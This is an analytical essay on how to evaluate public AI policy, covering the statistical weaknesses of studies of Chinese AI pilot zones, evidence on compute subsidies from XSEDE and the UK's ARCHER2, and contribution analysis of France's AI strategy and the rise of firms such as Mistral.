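China began designating AI pilot zones in 2019 to try out AI applications and new policies, and cities apply to become one. Researchers have since published many difference-in-differences studies of the zones. *Unlocking Green Growth* (2026) covers 267 cities from 2007 to 2023 and finds that the zones raised "green economic efficiency", a measure of a city's output relative to the resources it uses and the pollution it causes. *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience* (2026) covers 283 cities from 2010 to 2023 and finds that the zones raised an index of urban resilience by 0.038. Other researchers credit the zones with better environmental and social ratings for listed companies.

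The choice of cities is the main reason to doubt these results. The *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020), from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, assign the zones to cities that already have strong AI resources, such as top universities, national laboratories and leading technology companies. The plan was for about 20 zones by 2023. The studies therefore compare Beijing, Shanghai and a few other strong cities with about 250 mostly weaker ones.

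Researchers usually defend such a comparison by showing that the two groups moved in parallel before the policy. This check is useful but, as with synthetic control, it cannot rule out a later shock that favours one group. Generative AI spread during the last year or so of both studies' data, and cities with leading technology companies were better placed to benefit from it whether or not they had a zone. The number of positive findings adds little reassurance, because the studies use the same few cities. If those cities pulled ahead after 2019 for reasons other than the policy, every outcome that rises with prosperity will appear to show a positive effect.

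Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, found that most of the country's policy experiments since 1980 took place in favourable locations. An earlier version of the paper put the share in economically better-off places at more than 80%, and the database covers 633 experiments, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Wang and Yang also found that local politicians made special efforts during trials that they could not repeat when the policy went national. An accurate estimate of the effect of measures in the AI zones would therefore probably overstate their effect across China.

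The staggered start of the zones adds a technical problem. Beijing's zone dates from February 2019 and Shanghai's from May, according to the list in *Technological Transformation of Environmental Governance*, and China's Ministry of Science and Technology had set up 11 by March 2020. The standard regression compares late starters partly with early starters, whose own zones are already having an effect. Suppose that cities A and B would each have filed 100 AI patents a year without a zone, and that a zone adds 10 more for each year it has been running. A's zone starts in 2019 and B's in 2021:

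| Year | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 100 | 100 |
| 2020 | 120 | 100 |
| 2022 | 140 | 120 |

B gains 20 patents between 2020 and 2022, all because of its zone. A also gains 20, so comparing B with A gives an estimated effect of zero. Newer versions of the method avoid this by comparing each city only with cities that have no zone yet. *Artificial intelligence policy and the distortion of green innovation*, which examines a separate set of Chinese zones for applying AI, uses both the newer and standard methods. The error is probably small in the pilot-zone studies, since over 90% of the cities never got a zone and supply most of the comparison.

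Staggered award dates can help. Cities that won a zone in 2021 resemble the 2019 winners far more than ordinary cities do, so they would make a better comparison group for 2019 and 2020. But the comparison ends after two years, when the later cities get their own zones.

Effects also cross city boundaries. Suppose a zone brings its city 12 additional AI firms, 5 of which moved there from a comparison city. Difference-in-differences adds the other city's loss to the zone's gain, giving an estimated effect of 17, although China has gained only 7 firms. Knowledge spillovers lead to underestimates instead, because they improve outcomes in the comparison cities too. *The network advantage* (2026) concerns the benefits that Chinese regions draw from one another's science when they develop AI patents, so it is risky to assume that zones don't affect cities without one.

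*Unlocking Green Growth* describes the zones as a combination of infrastructure investment, subsidies and institutional reforms. Even with a perfect estimate of their combined effect, a government that wanted to copy only the subsidies would not know whether the subsidies had made any difference.

### Police data and commercial software

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked a narrower question, whether government data helps Chinese facial recognition firms develop commercial products, and found a better comparison. Comparing firms that work for the police with firms that don't would have been misleading, because the police may hire better firms, and a police contract brings money, reputation and political connections as well as surveillance video.

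They therefore compared firms that had all won police contracts. Some contracts came from areas where the authorities had bought more high-resolution street cameras than the median area, which meant more video for training algorithms. The others came from areas with fewer cameras. As the outcome, the researchers counted the software products that each firm registered with the government, and sorted them into commercial and government software.

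Firms with data-rich contracts went on to release about two more commercial products over three years than firms with data-poor ones. They also produced more government software, so the police work did not simply take engineers away from commercial work. The two groups' trends did not differ before the contracts. Beraja and colleagues also ruled out other explanations, such as data-rich contracts giving firms better access to capital or local markets.

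This is stronger evidence than the studies of the pilot zones, and it concerns AI firms directly. However, every firm in the comparison already had a police contract, so the result shows only the effect of more data on such firms, not the effect of the contracts themselves. Some of the additional products may also have replaced products that other Chinese firms would have sold. Beraja and colleagues plausibly suggest that government data contributed to the rise of China's facial recognition industry, but an estimate for individual firms does not show how large that contribution was.

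### Counting patents

Most studies of innovation policy count patents rather than software registrations. Patent records exist for many countries and go back decades. Howell calls patents an imperfect measure, partly because firms can protect inventions in other ways. AI companies often keep their methods secret or publish them instead. University researchers rarely patent. The unfunded applicants in the Norwegian study averaged 0.04 patents in three years, and Adda and colleagues found no effect of grants on patents except in technology, where grants led to more citations.

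Researchers also have to decide which patents concern AI. *The network advantage* follows common practice and combines the patent office's technical categories with keywords. Keywords are a weak point in a study of AI policy, because firms in cities that subsidise AI have a reason to describe ordinary software as AI. This relabelling raises the count of AI patents in the zones but not elsewhere, so difference-in-differences counts relabelled software as new AI inventions.

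Subsidies can also encourage firms to file patents of little value. *Artificial intelligence policy and the distortion of green innovation* is mainly about this problem. Weighting patents by later citations reduces it, but citations take years to accumulate, and an auditor reviewing a recent AI programme may not have that long. Counting software products is quicker, although a minor update may count as much as a widely used product.

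### From single schemes to a national strategy

Adding up the estimates for a country's grants, vouchers and zones would probably give the wrong total, even if every estimate were right.

Research chairs and allocations of computing time often go to the same people. Suppose that each alone leads to 2 more papers but both together lead to 10, because the professor needs the machine, which is of little use without someone who can run it. An evaluator who compares chair-holders with and without computing time finds an effect of 8 papers. Another, who compares scientists with computing time who do and don't hold chairs, also finds 8. Adding the two estimates gives 16 papers, but the two schemes together produced 10.

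Evaluations can instead understate the effect of funding when one scheme can replace another. If either of two federal funds would pay for a firm's project, closing only one would change nothing, so a careful evaluation of each fund would find no effect, even though closing both would end the project. The Canadian cluster firms' answers about other federal money suggest that such substitution is fairly common.

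Comparisons within a country also miss any effect that is the same for all firms. If a strategy's publicity and training courses raise AI use by 5 percentage points among all firms, and a voucher adds another 10 points for those that receive one, the gap between recipients and unsuccessful applicants is 10 points, because both groups gained the first 5. To measure that shared gain, an evaluator would have to compare the country with others, which is difficult for other reasons.

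A programme's effect on each firm can also depend on its size. If 400 firms receive AI vouchers, they can easily find consultants, but 100,000 firms will compete for the same consultants and push up their fees, so each voucher will have less effect. Howell similarly notes that her results on American energy grants do not show what the programme did to venture finance in the energy industry as a whole, or how large the programme should be.

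Finally, the estimates cover only the parts of a strategy with enough winners and losers to compare. About a third of the French strategy's second-phase budget was for the nine university clusters, and nine winners and a few losing bids are far too few for any of these methods. Howell, by comparison, used 428 competitions. A total based on the available studies would therefore cover the small grants well but leave out the largest items.

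Comparing whole fields of research captures some effects that comparisons between applicants miss. Adda and colleagues describe a study by Azoulay and others of how NIH funding affects private companies. An additional $10 million for an area of medical research led to 2.3 more private patents, and half of the patents linked to NIH funding concerned diseases other than the one funded. An evaluator who followed only the grant-holders' own patents would have missed most of this effect. The same design would be harder to use for AI, because a new method can spread within months to the fields meant to serve as the comparison.

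## Measuring what compute subsidies add

Computing power is among the most expensive items in many national AI strategies. The UK is putting more than £1 billion into its AI Research Resource, a set of public computers that researchers and start-ups can use for AI, according to a June 2026 hearing in the British parliament (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). A compute subsidy is in one way easier to evaluate than a research chair, because an hour of computing is a fairly standard unit with a market price. But auditors still have to find out how many of the hours users would have got elsewhere, and what research the remaining hours led to.

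### What the user would have done instead

Suppose a university lab gets 10,000 free hours on a graphics processing unit (GPU). Without the subsidy, the lab might have rented the hours from a cloud company, applied for time on another public machine, run a smaller experiment or dropped the project. If it would have dropped the project, the subsidy adds 10,000 hours. If it would have paid for a 4,000-hour experiment, the subsidy adds 6,000, and if it would have rented all 10,000, the subsidy adds no computing.

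The government pays for every hour but gains only the additional ones:

cost per additional hour = subsidy per hour ÷ share of hours that users would not have bought

If the subsidy is $2 an hour and users would have bought 40% of the hours anyway, each additional hour costs $2 ÷ 0.6 = $3.33.

| Share of hours that users would have bought anyway | Cost per additional hour |
|---|---|
| 0% | $2.00 |
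| 20% | $2.50 |
| 40% | $3.33 |
| 60% | $5.00 |
| 80% | $10.00 |

The cost rises faster further down the table. An auditor who underestimates the share by 20 percentage points understates the cost by $1.67 an hour if the true share is 60%, and by $5 an hour if it is 80%.

When the $2 pays for an hour the lab would have bought anyway, the lab keeps the money it would have spent on the cloud and may hire a research assistant with it. That part of the subsidy is not wasted, because it works like an ordinary research grant. Parliament may be happy with that, but it is a weak argument for building a supercomputer, since a grant would have been simpler.

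Some users could have run their work on other public machines. For the UK, *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr, 2025) lists the national supercomputer, a separate system for particle physics and astronomy, smaller regional and university machines, and foreign machines available through EuroHPC, a partnership that pools supercomputers from 35 countries. Suppose users would have bought 40% of the subsidised hours themselves and run another 20% on one of these machines. Only the remaining 40% are then additional for the users, at $5 each. But if the other machine has a queue, the next project in line takes the hours those users no longer need. The country gains those hours too, and the cost per additional hour is again $3.33. To choose between the two figures, an evaluator has to know how full the other machines were.

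It is harder to judge what subsidised compute adds for start-ups than for university labs. Sir Ian Chapman, the head of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, told the Public Accounts Committee that UKRI does not really charge start-ups. They apply as researchers do, and a panel compares the applications mainly on excellence, novelty and impact. Emran Mian, the senior official at the science ministry, added that compute is often by far the largest cost of an AI start-up, and that free access "really accelerates their journey". That may be right, but investors in AI firms know about this cost and expect to pay for it. The firms a panel likes best are probably also the ones investors like best, so the panel may be choosing those that would have bought the most compute anyway.

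Another drawback of a zero price is that a firm will take hours it would not buy even at 50 cents each. These hours are additional, but each is probably worth much less than the $2 it costs the state.

### Awards cut to fit supply

The cost of an additional hour is of limited use to an auditor who does not know what additional hours lead to. The best evidence on their effects comes from XSEDE, a network of US supercomputers that the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded until 2022. *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, an October 2024 draft by Boudou and McKeon, examines 711 XSEDE projects that began between 2015 and 2022.

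Comparing heavy users with light ones would have been misleading, because strong projects tend to ask for more hours and get them. XSEDE's procedure offered a way round this. Researchers applied with detailed calculations and the results of test runs. A committee of about 60 computational scientists then judged how many hours each project needed, and its members made their individual assessments without knowing how many hours were available in total. The committee's recommendations usually added up to more than the machines could supply, so staff cut them with a formula:

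award = (1 − G) × (Rn + F × Ro) × S

Rn is the part of the recommended hours for NSF-funded work, and Ro is the rest. F gives priority to NSF-funded work, and S cuts small awards less than large ones. G is the general cut, which staff set each time so that the awards fit the supply.

Suppose a project needs 100,000 hours, half of them for NSF-funded work, and that F is 0.8 and S is 1. If demand is low and G is 0.1, the project gets 0.9 × (50,000 + 40,000) = 81,000 hours. If demand is high and G is 0.4, it gets 54,000. The 27,000-hour difference comes from what other applicants requested, not from anything the researchers did.

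Boudou and McKeon therefore looked at the share of the recommended hours that each project received, which is 81% or 54% in the example. They controlled for the formula's other inputs, the recommended amount and the share of NSF funding, and compared projects in the same field that started in the same year. All of these projects received an award, so the comparison is between awards of different sizes, rather than between winners and losers as in regression discontinuity. That suits compute, because evaluators usually need to know how many hours to provide, not whether to provide any.

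They found that projects with a larger share of what they needed published more. The size of the effect needs some care:

change in ln(papers) = 0.902 × change in the share received

If the share of recommended hours rises by ten percentage points, the number of papers is multiplied by e^0.0902, an increase of about 9%. Boudou and McKeon put the increase at 15% in the text of the draft. They seem to have taken the effect of going from none of the recommended hours to all of them, which is 146%, and divided it by ten, which overstates the effect of a small change. With the usual allowance for chance, the data are compatible with an increase of between 4% and 15%, so their figure is at the upper end.

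They also ran the analysis with the number of hours instead of the share, and found that 10% more hours led to about 6% more papers. This figure is more useful to a finance ministry deciding how much computing to pay for. It also shows that an additional paper takes more computing than the average paper. The average project received 35.7 million core-hours (a core-hour is an hour on one processor core, roughly XSEDE's unit) and led to 6.4 papers, or 5.6 million core-hours per paper. Another 3.57 million core-hours would have led to about 0.38 of a paper, or over nine million per additional paper. An auditor who simply divides hours by papers will understate the computing needed for each additional paper by about 40%.

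The hours also affected what people worked on. Projects with a larger share moved towards topics that fewer other XSEDE researchers studied, and their papers covered more topics on average. The evidence that the topics were newer is much weaker. Their average age hardly changed, and only the paper with the newest topics in each project became more up to date, by about 0.4 years per ten percentage points (the results table implies this figure, but the text gives four years). Average citations did not fall by a statistically significant amount, but the least-cited paper in each project did worse.

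Results about a project's most novel or least-cited paper are hard to interpret when some projects publish more papers than others. A project with ten papers is more likely than one with five to have a very novel paper and a rarely cited one. Some of these changes would therefore have appeared even if the additional hours had only produced more papers of the same kind.

### What could still be wrong with the XSEDE estimate

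Boudou and McKeon found no relation between the share a project received and the lead researcher's seniority, university, earlier papers or earlier citations. People who asked for far more than the committee thought they needed did not receive a different share either. This is good evidence that the cuts were close to random after allowing for the formula.

The most important remaining problem is which papers Boudou and McKeon counted. They included papers that acknowledged XSEDE or that researchers reported to it. Suppose a chemist needs 100,000 hours, gets 60,000 from XSEDE and runs the remaining simulations on a university cluster. The resulting paper may thank only the cluster and so go uncounted, even though the research took place. The estimate of what XSEDE's hours added then comes out too high. Boudou and McKeon argue that few researchers had such an alternative, because university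 clusters were too small and large simulations often cannot be split between machines. That is plausible for a simulation of colliding black holes, but an AI lab that wants to fine-tune a medium-sized model can usually rent the computing power it needs.

Renewals raise another problem. Projects that asked for more hours had to show progress, so the committee may have been generous to productive ones. But the formula cut large recommendations more than small ones, which would have left those projects with a smaller share of the hours recommended for them. Boudou and McKeon conclude that, if anything, this makes their estimate too low.

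However, they may not have fully removed the effect of project size. They control for the logarithm of the recommended hours, so if XSEDE's size factor followed a different curve, the share would still partly reflect project size. They also dropped 230 projects for which they found no papers. These projects had not received noticeably smaller shares than the others, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

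Even a perfect estimate from XSEDE would not transfer directly to a new national machine. XSEDE had a fixed supply of computing time, so one project's gain was another's loss, whereas a new machine can give every project more time at once. If two labs are racing for the same result, giving extra hours to both may produce fewer additional discoveries than giving them to one. The sample also has few projects like those an AI strategy supports, as the most common fields were materials research and biophysics.

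### Universities before and after their first computer

In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi studied a period when researchers had almost no alternative to a computer on their own campus. They compiled a database of 2,200 computers at 184 American research universities between 1950 and 1970. A large machine cost about $15 million in today's money, and universities often had to wait for a donation or a federal grant, so similar institutions got theirs years apart. New York University installed a UNIVAC I in 1952, six years before the University of Chicago did. Outside universities could send data to a centre in Los Angeles, but for less than an hour a day.

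Universities that got a computer early may have been growing faster anyway. Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore also compared subjects within each university, using the share of papers from 1940 to 1944 that involved calculation by hand or by mechanical device. Subjects with a lot of such calculation had the most to gain. The method is a triple difference:

effect = (growth in calculation-heavy subjects − growth in other subjects) where there is a computer − (the same gap) where there is none yet

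If calculation-heavy subjects grew by 50% and other subjects by 30% at universities with a computer, while the same groups grew by 35% and 25% at universities still waiting for one, the estimated effect is (50 − 30) − (35 − 25) = 10 percentage points. Anything that helped all subjects at a university equally cancels out.

Ten years after a computer arrived, calculation-heavy subjects in the physical sciences were publishing about 15% more than other subjects as a result, and their papers received about 22% more citations. In the social sciences, the gains were 10% in publications and 32% in citations. Research also shifted from empirical work towards simulation and new methods. Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that computers helped most where scientists already knew what they wanted to calculate but had been unable to calculate it.

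This is probably an upper limit on what a compute subsidy can achieve now, since it compares having a computer with having none. Part of the effect may also be displacement, if physicists moved to the universities that had computers. The ten-year timescale also matters for auditors, because most programmes come up for renewal much sooner.

### Why heavy users look so productive

In the same history, a simple comparison greatly overstates the effect of computers. Aldighieri and Malpassi found that researchers who took up computers received 4.3 times as many citations as those who did not, even after adjusting for observable differences. But the adopters were already more experienced and more productive, so most of that gap is weak evidence of what computers did. The effects that Aldighieri and Malpassi attribute to computers are far smaller.

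Much of the evidence on AI research is correlational. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), a review of 6,517 papers on the large models behind today's AI systems, found that more computing power was associated with more citations. But well-known labs attract computing power, talented students and citations. An auditor who used this correlation to value a subsidy would attribute to the GPUs some citations that were due to the labs' reputation.

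In a survey published in 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, AI researchers reported that a shortage of talent limited them more than a shortage of compute. A lab in that position will gain little from extra computing hours until it can hire someone to use them. But the survey covered AI researchers in general, and those who apply for public computing time presumably need it most. Demand for compute has also risen a great deal since the survey.

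What a subsidy adds therefore depends as much on who gets the compute hours as on how many there are. Bianchini (2025), in *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science*, warns that combining AI and supercomputing is deepening global inequalities in access to computing power and expertise. Within a country, a lab with poor access is less likely than a famous one to do the work without a subsidy, so its subsidised hours are more likely to be additional. But it may also achieve less with them. A panel that ranks applicants by excellence considers how much a lab could achieve with the hours, but not whether it would have done the work anyway.

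### What is a national supercomputer worth?

Herr's evaluation of ARCHER2, the British national supercomputer, is unusual because it states its counterfactuals. Herr compares ARCHER2 with having no national machine for the research ARCHER2 supports, and with keeping its predecessor, ARCHER, running. UKRI's engineering research council commissioned the evaluation from the consultancy London Economics.

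| | ARCHER2 instead of no machine | ARCHER instead of no machine | ARCHER2 instead of ARCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits (£ million) | 4,265.8 | 1,463.8 | 2,801.9 |
| Public costs (£ million) | 511.5 | 217.2 | 294.3 |
| Benefits per £1 | £8.30 | £6.70 | £9.50 |

EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that hosts the machine, used the first ratio as the headline of *Supercomputer delivers £8 for every £1 spent* (2026) and announced an "eightfold return on investment". Herr's 90% range runs from £4.60 to £24.10.

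Keeping the old machine is the more realistic alternative, and the benefits of ARCHER2 are about a third smaller when measured against it. The benefit-cost ratio still rises because the public cost falls by about 42%. Herr concedes that it might not have been possible to keep the old machine running, as it was at the end of its life and would have needed more maintenance.

The research grants pose a larger problem. Of the £512 million cost, about £100 million is for buying and running ARCHER2, and the other £412 million is grant money for the people who used it. Spillovers from their research to the rest of the economy make up 87% of the benefits. Comparing these totals with a scenario without the machine assumes that the state would otherwise have saved the grant money. But a research council with a fixed budget would probably have given it to other scientists, whose work would have had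 its own spillovers. In that case, the machine should be credited only with the difference in spillovers, and its cost is only the £100 million.

Herr's figures imply spillovers of about £9 for each £1 of grants. The table shows what ARCHER2 would be worth if the same grants had gone to research that did not need it:

| Spillovers per £1 of grants spent on other research | Benefits due to ARCHER2 (£ million) | Benefits per £1 spent on ARCHER2 |
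|---|---|---|
| £7 | 1,383 | £13.90 |
| £8 | 971 | £9.70 |
| £9 | 559 | £5.60 |
| £10 | 147 | £1.50 |

ARCHER2 looks like an excellent or a mediocre investment depending on whether research with a supercomputer is somewhat more or somewhat less valuable than other research. Nobody can measure spillovers accurately enough to distinguish £7 from £10.

Herr also gives a figure without the spillovers, £5.20 for each £1 spent on the machine, and part of it rests on a more careful counterfactual. For research that could have run in the cloud, Herr counts the avoided cloud bill as the benefit. For other research, the benefit is the value of the additional citations compared with similar papers. The cloud estimate is still likely to be too high, because valuing every hour at the cloud price assumes that researchers would have bought them all. Many would have run fewer simulations, giving up those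 that were worth less to them than that price.

In the same month that UKRI released the evaluation, the National Audit Office reported on how UKRI uses figures like these. Its report on spending by the British science ministry, *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026), covers business cases for laboratories, ships and computers. The auditors found that the economic analysis had clearly taken a lot of time, but that UKRI's decision-makers relied mainly on qualitative judgements of scientific merit. They thought benefit-cost ratios were less likely to be useful here than in other fields because it is hard to predict what an individual facility will lead to.

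That seems right given the range for ARCHER2. If one proposed machine has an estimated ratio of 8 and another of 12, and either could be anywhere between 5 and 24, the ratios are a poor reason to prefer the second. But the auditors also found that the business cases did not make clear how uncertain the benefits were, and a decision-maker might reasonably ignore a ratio and still want to know that it could be £1.50.

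The science ministry has since told officials to keep the main part of a business case to 12 pages. An official told the parliamentary hearing that some had previously run to 400. The change should speed up decisions, which matters a great deal for computers. But officials may leave out the description of what researchers would do without the machine, or put it in an annex where it is hard to find, and an evaluator will need it five years later.

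### What delay costs

Supercomputers age much faster than other research facilities. The National Audit Office puts their useful life at around five years, because suppliers stop supporting old systems and newer ones overtake them. ARCHER2 was the 22nd fastest computer in the world when it opened in November 2021 and had fallen to 88th by the time of the audit. It opened 18 months late because its new hardware and software needed more testing than expected. If it had opened on time, it would have ranked 13th.

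To see why delay is so expensive, suppose that a machine's first year is worth 100 to researchers and that each later year is worth 30% less than the one before:

100 + 70 + 49 + 34 + 24 = 277

If the government has already bought the machine and it opens a year late, the most valuable year is lost. If the supplier's support still ends on the original date, the machine loses 20% of its operating time but 36% of its value (100 out of 277). If support continues for an extra year, the machine delivers 70 + 49 + 34 + 24 + 17 = 194, a loss of 30%.

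A delay before the purchase reduces the machine's value less than a delay after it, because the government can buy newer chips for the same money. But users still have to wait, and some will rent computing from a cloud company and get used to it. By the time the public machine opens, a larger share of its hours will replace computing that people were already paying for. If that share rises from 40% to 60%, the cost of each additional hour rises from $3.33 to $5, even though the price of the machine has not changed.

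Canada's federal government gave the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs shared computers for researchers, C$40 million between 2021 and 2026 to expand dedicated computing capacity for AI. Evaluators at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada found delays of one to two years in nearly every part of the project. The Alliance was about a year late in asking for bids and 21 months late in choosing the systems, and preparing the data centres took up to two years longer than planned. Work that should have ended by mid-2023 slipped to as late as March 2025, a year before the funding was due to end.

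The evaluators blame the two-year delay on procurement that involved many organisations, a shortage of equipment and slow agreement on how to share out the GPUs. The country's three AI institutes wanted the machines quickly, while the Alliance and the department wanted time to make sure access was fair across the country. Meanwhile, large language models had increased demand so much that the government announced a further C$2 billion for AI computing in 2024. People involved called the project a temporary stopgap, but because of the delay it missed much of the period it was meant to cover.

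The UK has a different problem, a gap between one machine closing and the next opening. ARCHER2 was due to shut down in November 2026, but its replacement is not due to be switched on until December 2027, and researchers will get access from early 2028. The auditors trace this to slow decisions. Reviews in 2021 and 2023 called for a plan to replace old systems, the government cancelled a much faster machine in 2024 because it could not afford it, and the plan came only in July 2025. The new machine is expected to cost up to £750 million to build and run for five years.

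Chapman told MPs in June that there should be no gap for users. UKRI had paid for several smaller systems, which together would provide more capacity from November than ARCHER2 did. One of them, the Mary Coombs computer in the north-west of England, is by itself about as fast as ARCHER2. This is reassuring about total capacity, but ARCHER2 exists for the largest simulations, especially in materials science, and some of those need one large machine of the right type. Calculations per second do not show whether the old programs will run well on the new computers.

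The gap could be useful to evaluators because ARCHER2's users lose their machine on a date unrelated to the quality of their work, and EPCC has records of how much computing each of them used. An evaluator could compare later publications from groups that depended heavily on ARCHER2 with those from groups in the same field that used it little. Because of the stopgap machines, this comparison would measure what a large central machine adds to a collection of smaller ones, rather than the effect of having no national supercomputer. That is closer to the choice ministers face.

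### AI schemes without an estimate

ARCHER2 is mainly a machine for scientific simulation. There seems to be no published estimate of what schemes that provide computing specifically for AI have added. These schemes include the British AI Research Resource, EuroHPC's AI computing, the Japanese and Indian governments' subsidies, and the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), through which the NSF gives researchers access to computing from public centres and private companies. Some are too young for an estimate of their effect on research, but evaluators could already study how many of the hours users would have bought without the subsidy.

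A count of papers would not show what a compute subsidy added. Aldighieri and Malpassi, for example, thank the NAIRR pilot for computing from two AI companies, SambaNova and Groq, so the pilot could fairly list their study of early computers among its results. But they also had research grants, and an auditor cannot tell from the acknowledgement whether, without the pilot, they would have paid a cloud company for the same work or analysed fewer papers.

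Operators of public compute schemes could learn more than this with little extra effort, because computing time is easy to divide. XSEDE could give a project 81% of its hours, whereas a fund cannot sensibly divide a professorship in that way. A panel like the British one could record how many hours each project needs before it considers how many are available, and then cut the awards by a published formula. Evaluators would also need applicants to report all the computing they went on to use, from any source. Otherwise they would repeat the main weakness of the XSEDE study and mistake research that moved to another machine for research that never took place.

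## Tracing the chain of causes when no comparison group exists

Evaluators without a usable comparison group can use theory-based evaluation, which tests each link in the chain from the public money to the result. Dybdal (2016) describes attribution, the linking of results to a programme, as what separates evaluation from fields such as auditing. The French auditors moved into evaluation when they credited the second phase of France's AI strategy with helping to increase the number of French generative AI firms from one in early 2023 to about ten.

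### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator who had worked for his country's audit office, devised contribution analysis around 2000 for programmes that nobody can test by experiment. It has six steps, which TASO's *Contribution analysis*, a guide from a British centre for research on access to universities, takes from Mayne's later work:

1. Define the question of cause and effect, including which result is at issue.
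2. Write out the theory of change, which is the chain from the spending to the result, with the assumptions behind each link and the rival explanations.
3. Collect the existing evidence on each link and each rival.
4. Write the "contribution story" and find its weakest points.
5. Look for new evidence on those points.
6. Revise the story.

The evaluator may claim that the programme contributed if four conditions hold: the theory of how it works is reasonable, officials carried out the planned activities, the evidence confirms the chain of causes, and the evaluator has taken account of other influences. A delivery audit settles only the second condition.

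Mayne defines contribution more strictly than everyday usage does. A programme contributes if it is a necessary part of a package of causes that together bring about the result. Suppose an AI firm succeeds with a grant, a skilled team and a willing investor. If the team and the investor would have succeeded without the grant, the grant was not a contributing cause, although the firm spent all of it. A claim that a programme contributed is therefore still counterfactual, even when there is no comparison group.

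Befani and Mayne write in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* that contribution analysis aims to increase confidence that the programme had an effect. Mayne also argued that the opinions of the people involved should not be central, so an evaluator cannot complete the fourth step by asking grant-holders whether the grant mattered. Practice varies a good deal. *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*, from the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, acknowledges uncertainty about what the method involves and which claims it can support.

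### Process tracing

In contribution analysis, evaluators test each link in the causal chain, but the method offers little help in deciding how much weight to give a piece of evidence, so many borrow process tracing from political science. Before looking for evidence, they write down the main explanation and its rivals, draw up a timeline, and work out what traces each explanation would have left.

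Political scientists classify evidence by how strongly it can support or undermine a claim. Suppose the claim is that a grant enabled a firm to train its first AI model. One "hoop test" is whether the grant arrived before the training began. Failing this test nearly rules out the claim, but passing it proves little, since plenty of grants arrive early. A "smoking gun" would be an email in which the firm's directors cancel the training and then reinstate it when the grant comes through. Such an email would nearly prove the claim, but its absence means little, because few firms write or keep such emails. Bennett, in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014), describes these tests in terms of probability. Of the two other tests, a "straw in the wind" slightly strengthens or weakens the claim, and a "doubly decisive" test settles the matter whatever the result.

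### The French firms and the official account

Guillaume Avrin, who coordinated the French strategy, described these firms in ActuIA's *After ChatGPT* (2024). In his account, LightOn was the only firm working on large generative models in early 2023, but by late 2024 there were more than a dozen "world-class" generative AI companies, including Mistral, H, Kyutai, Photoroom, Poolside, Dust and Gladia. The Cour des comptes lists the firms' specialities in almost the same order as Avrin had a year earlier, from text and images to agents, evaluation and health. The auditors probably relied on his account, so an evaluator should not treat the two as independent sources.

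The count also mixes new companies with old ones. Photoroom already sold a photo-editing app before 2023, so some of the increase comes from existing firms moving into generative AI or from officials starting to classify them as generative AI companies.

Four links could connect the strategy to these firms: research chairs trained the people, the public supercomputer Jean Zay gave the firms computing power, grants paid for their models, and the state bought shares in them. The rival explanations are the foreign laboratories in Paris, private capital and the worldwide AI boom. The timeline follows Mistral, which develops large language models, because it is the best-documented firm.

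| Date | The state | Mistral and the rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | Meta opens an AI laboratory in Paris |
| 2018 | The strategy begins | Google DeepMind opens in Paris |
| 2021 | Research institutes with 150 chairs start work | |
| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | | Mistral's founders set up the company |
| June 2023 | Officials announce generative AI grants and an extension of Jean Zay | Mistral raises €105 million |
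| September 2023 | | Mistral releases its first model |
| December 2023 | First money committed to the extension | Mistral raises $385 million |
| June 2024 | First grant money committed | |

### Testing each link

The link from the chairs does not hold for Mistral's founders. All three studied at French public institutions, and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, took a doctorate at the national computing institute Inria, according to Lightspeed's *Building With Mistral* (2023). But École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023) reports that Mensch had spent nearly three years at DeepMind before the company started, so he moved there in about 2020, before the institutes were running. The chairs may still have trained engineers whom Mistral and the other firms hired later. The institutes funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers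 in four years, and an evaluator could check how many of them now work at the ten firms.

Jean Zay opened in 2019 and is free for open research, so Mistral could in principle have used it. When the company released its first model, it thanked CoreWeave, an American cloud company, and the operators of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer in the EuroHPC partnership, but did not mention Jean Zay (Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023)). Acknowledgements can be incomplete, but if Mistral had used Jean Zay, it would probably have thanked those operators too. Leonardo is a public machine, so public computing did help Mistral, but the second phase of the French strategy did not provide that computing.

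An earlier project, BigScience, provides better evidence of Jean Zay's influence. Its researchers used the supercomputer to train BLOOM, a language model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3. The French auditors regard BLOOM as a scientific success that nobody turned into a product like ChatGPT, because the project lacked strong governance, a consortium of companies and enough money. But its engineers gained rare experience. If several later joined the French firms, the link from public computing to those firms would be stronger than Mistral's acknowledgements suggest.

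The grants came too late to explain the first wave of firms. The call for projects closed on 24 October 2023, according to Bpifrance's *Accélération des usages de l'IA générative* (2024). In April 2024 the French government (2024) was still promising to name the winners soon. By then Mistral had raised two rounds of funding, the first nearly double the call's €58 million budget. The state had paid out €9 million of that budget by mid-2025.

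The French auditors credit the call with a "catalytic effect" on the firms' funding and on decisions to develop open models, particularly for images. A promise of money can influence a firm before the money arrives, so this is possible for firms that were making those decisions in the second half of 2023. But the auditors cite no smoking gun, such as a contract in which an investor made its money conditional on the grant, or a board paper recording a change in the firm's plans after the call.

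The timing of state investment is consistent with an effect of the strategy's second phase. *Mistral AI* (Baker, 2023) reports that Bpifrance, the public investment bank, invested in Mistral's first round, and the bank also took part in rounds for Poolside in 2023 and H in 2024 (Bpifrance, 2025). But Lightspeed, an American fund, led Mistral's round, and more than a dozen other investors joined it. Bpifrance has also invested in AI since 2015, three years before the strategy began, and the measures in the second phase's budget do not include an investment fund of this kind. An auditor could count Bpifrance's stakes as an effect of French public policy, but hardly as an effect of the second phase.

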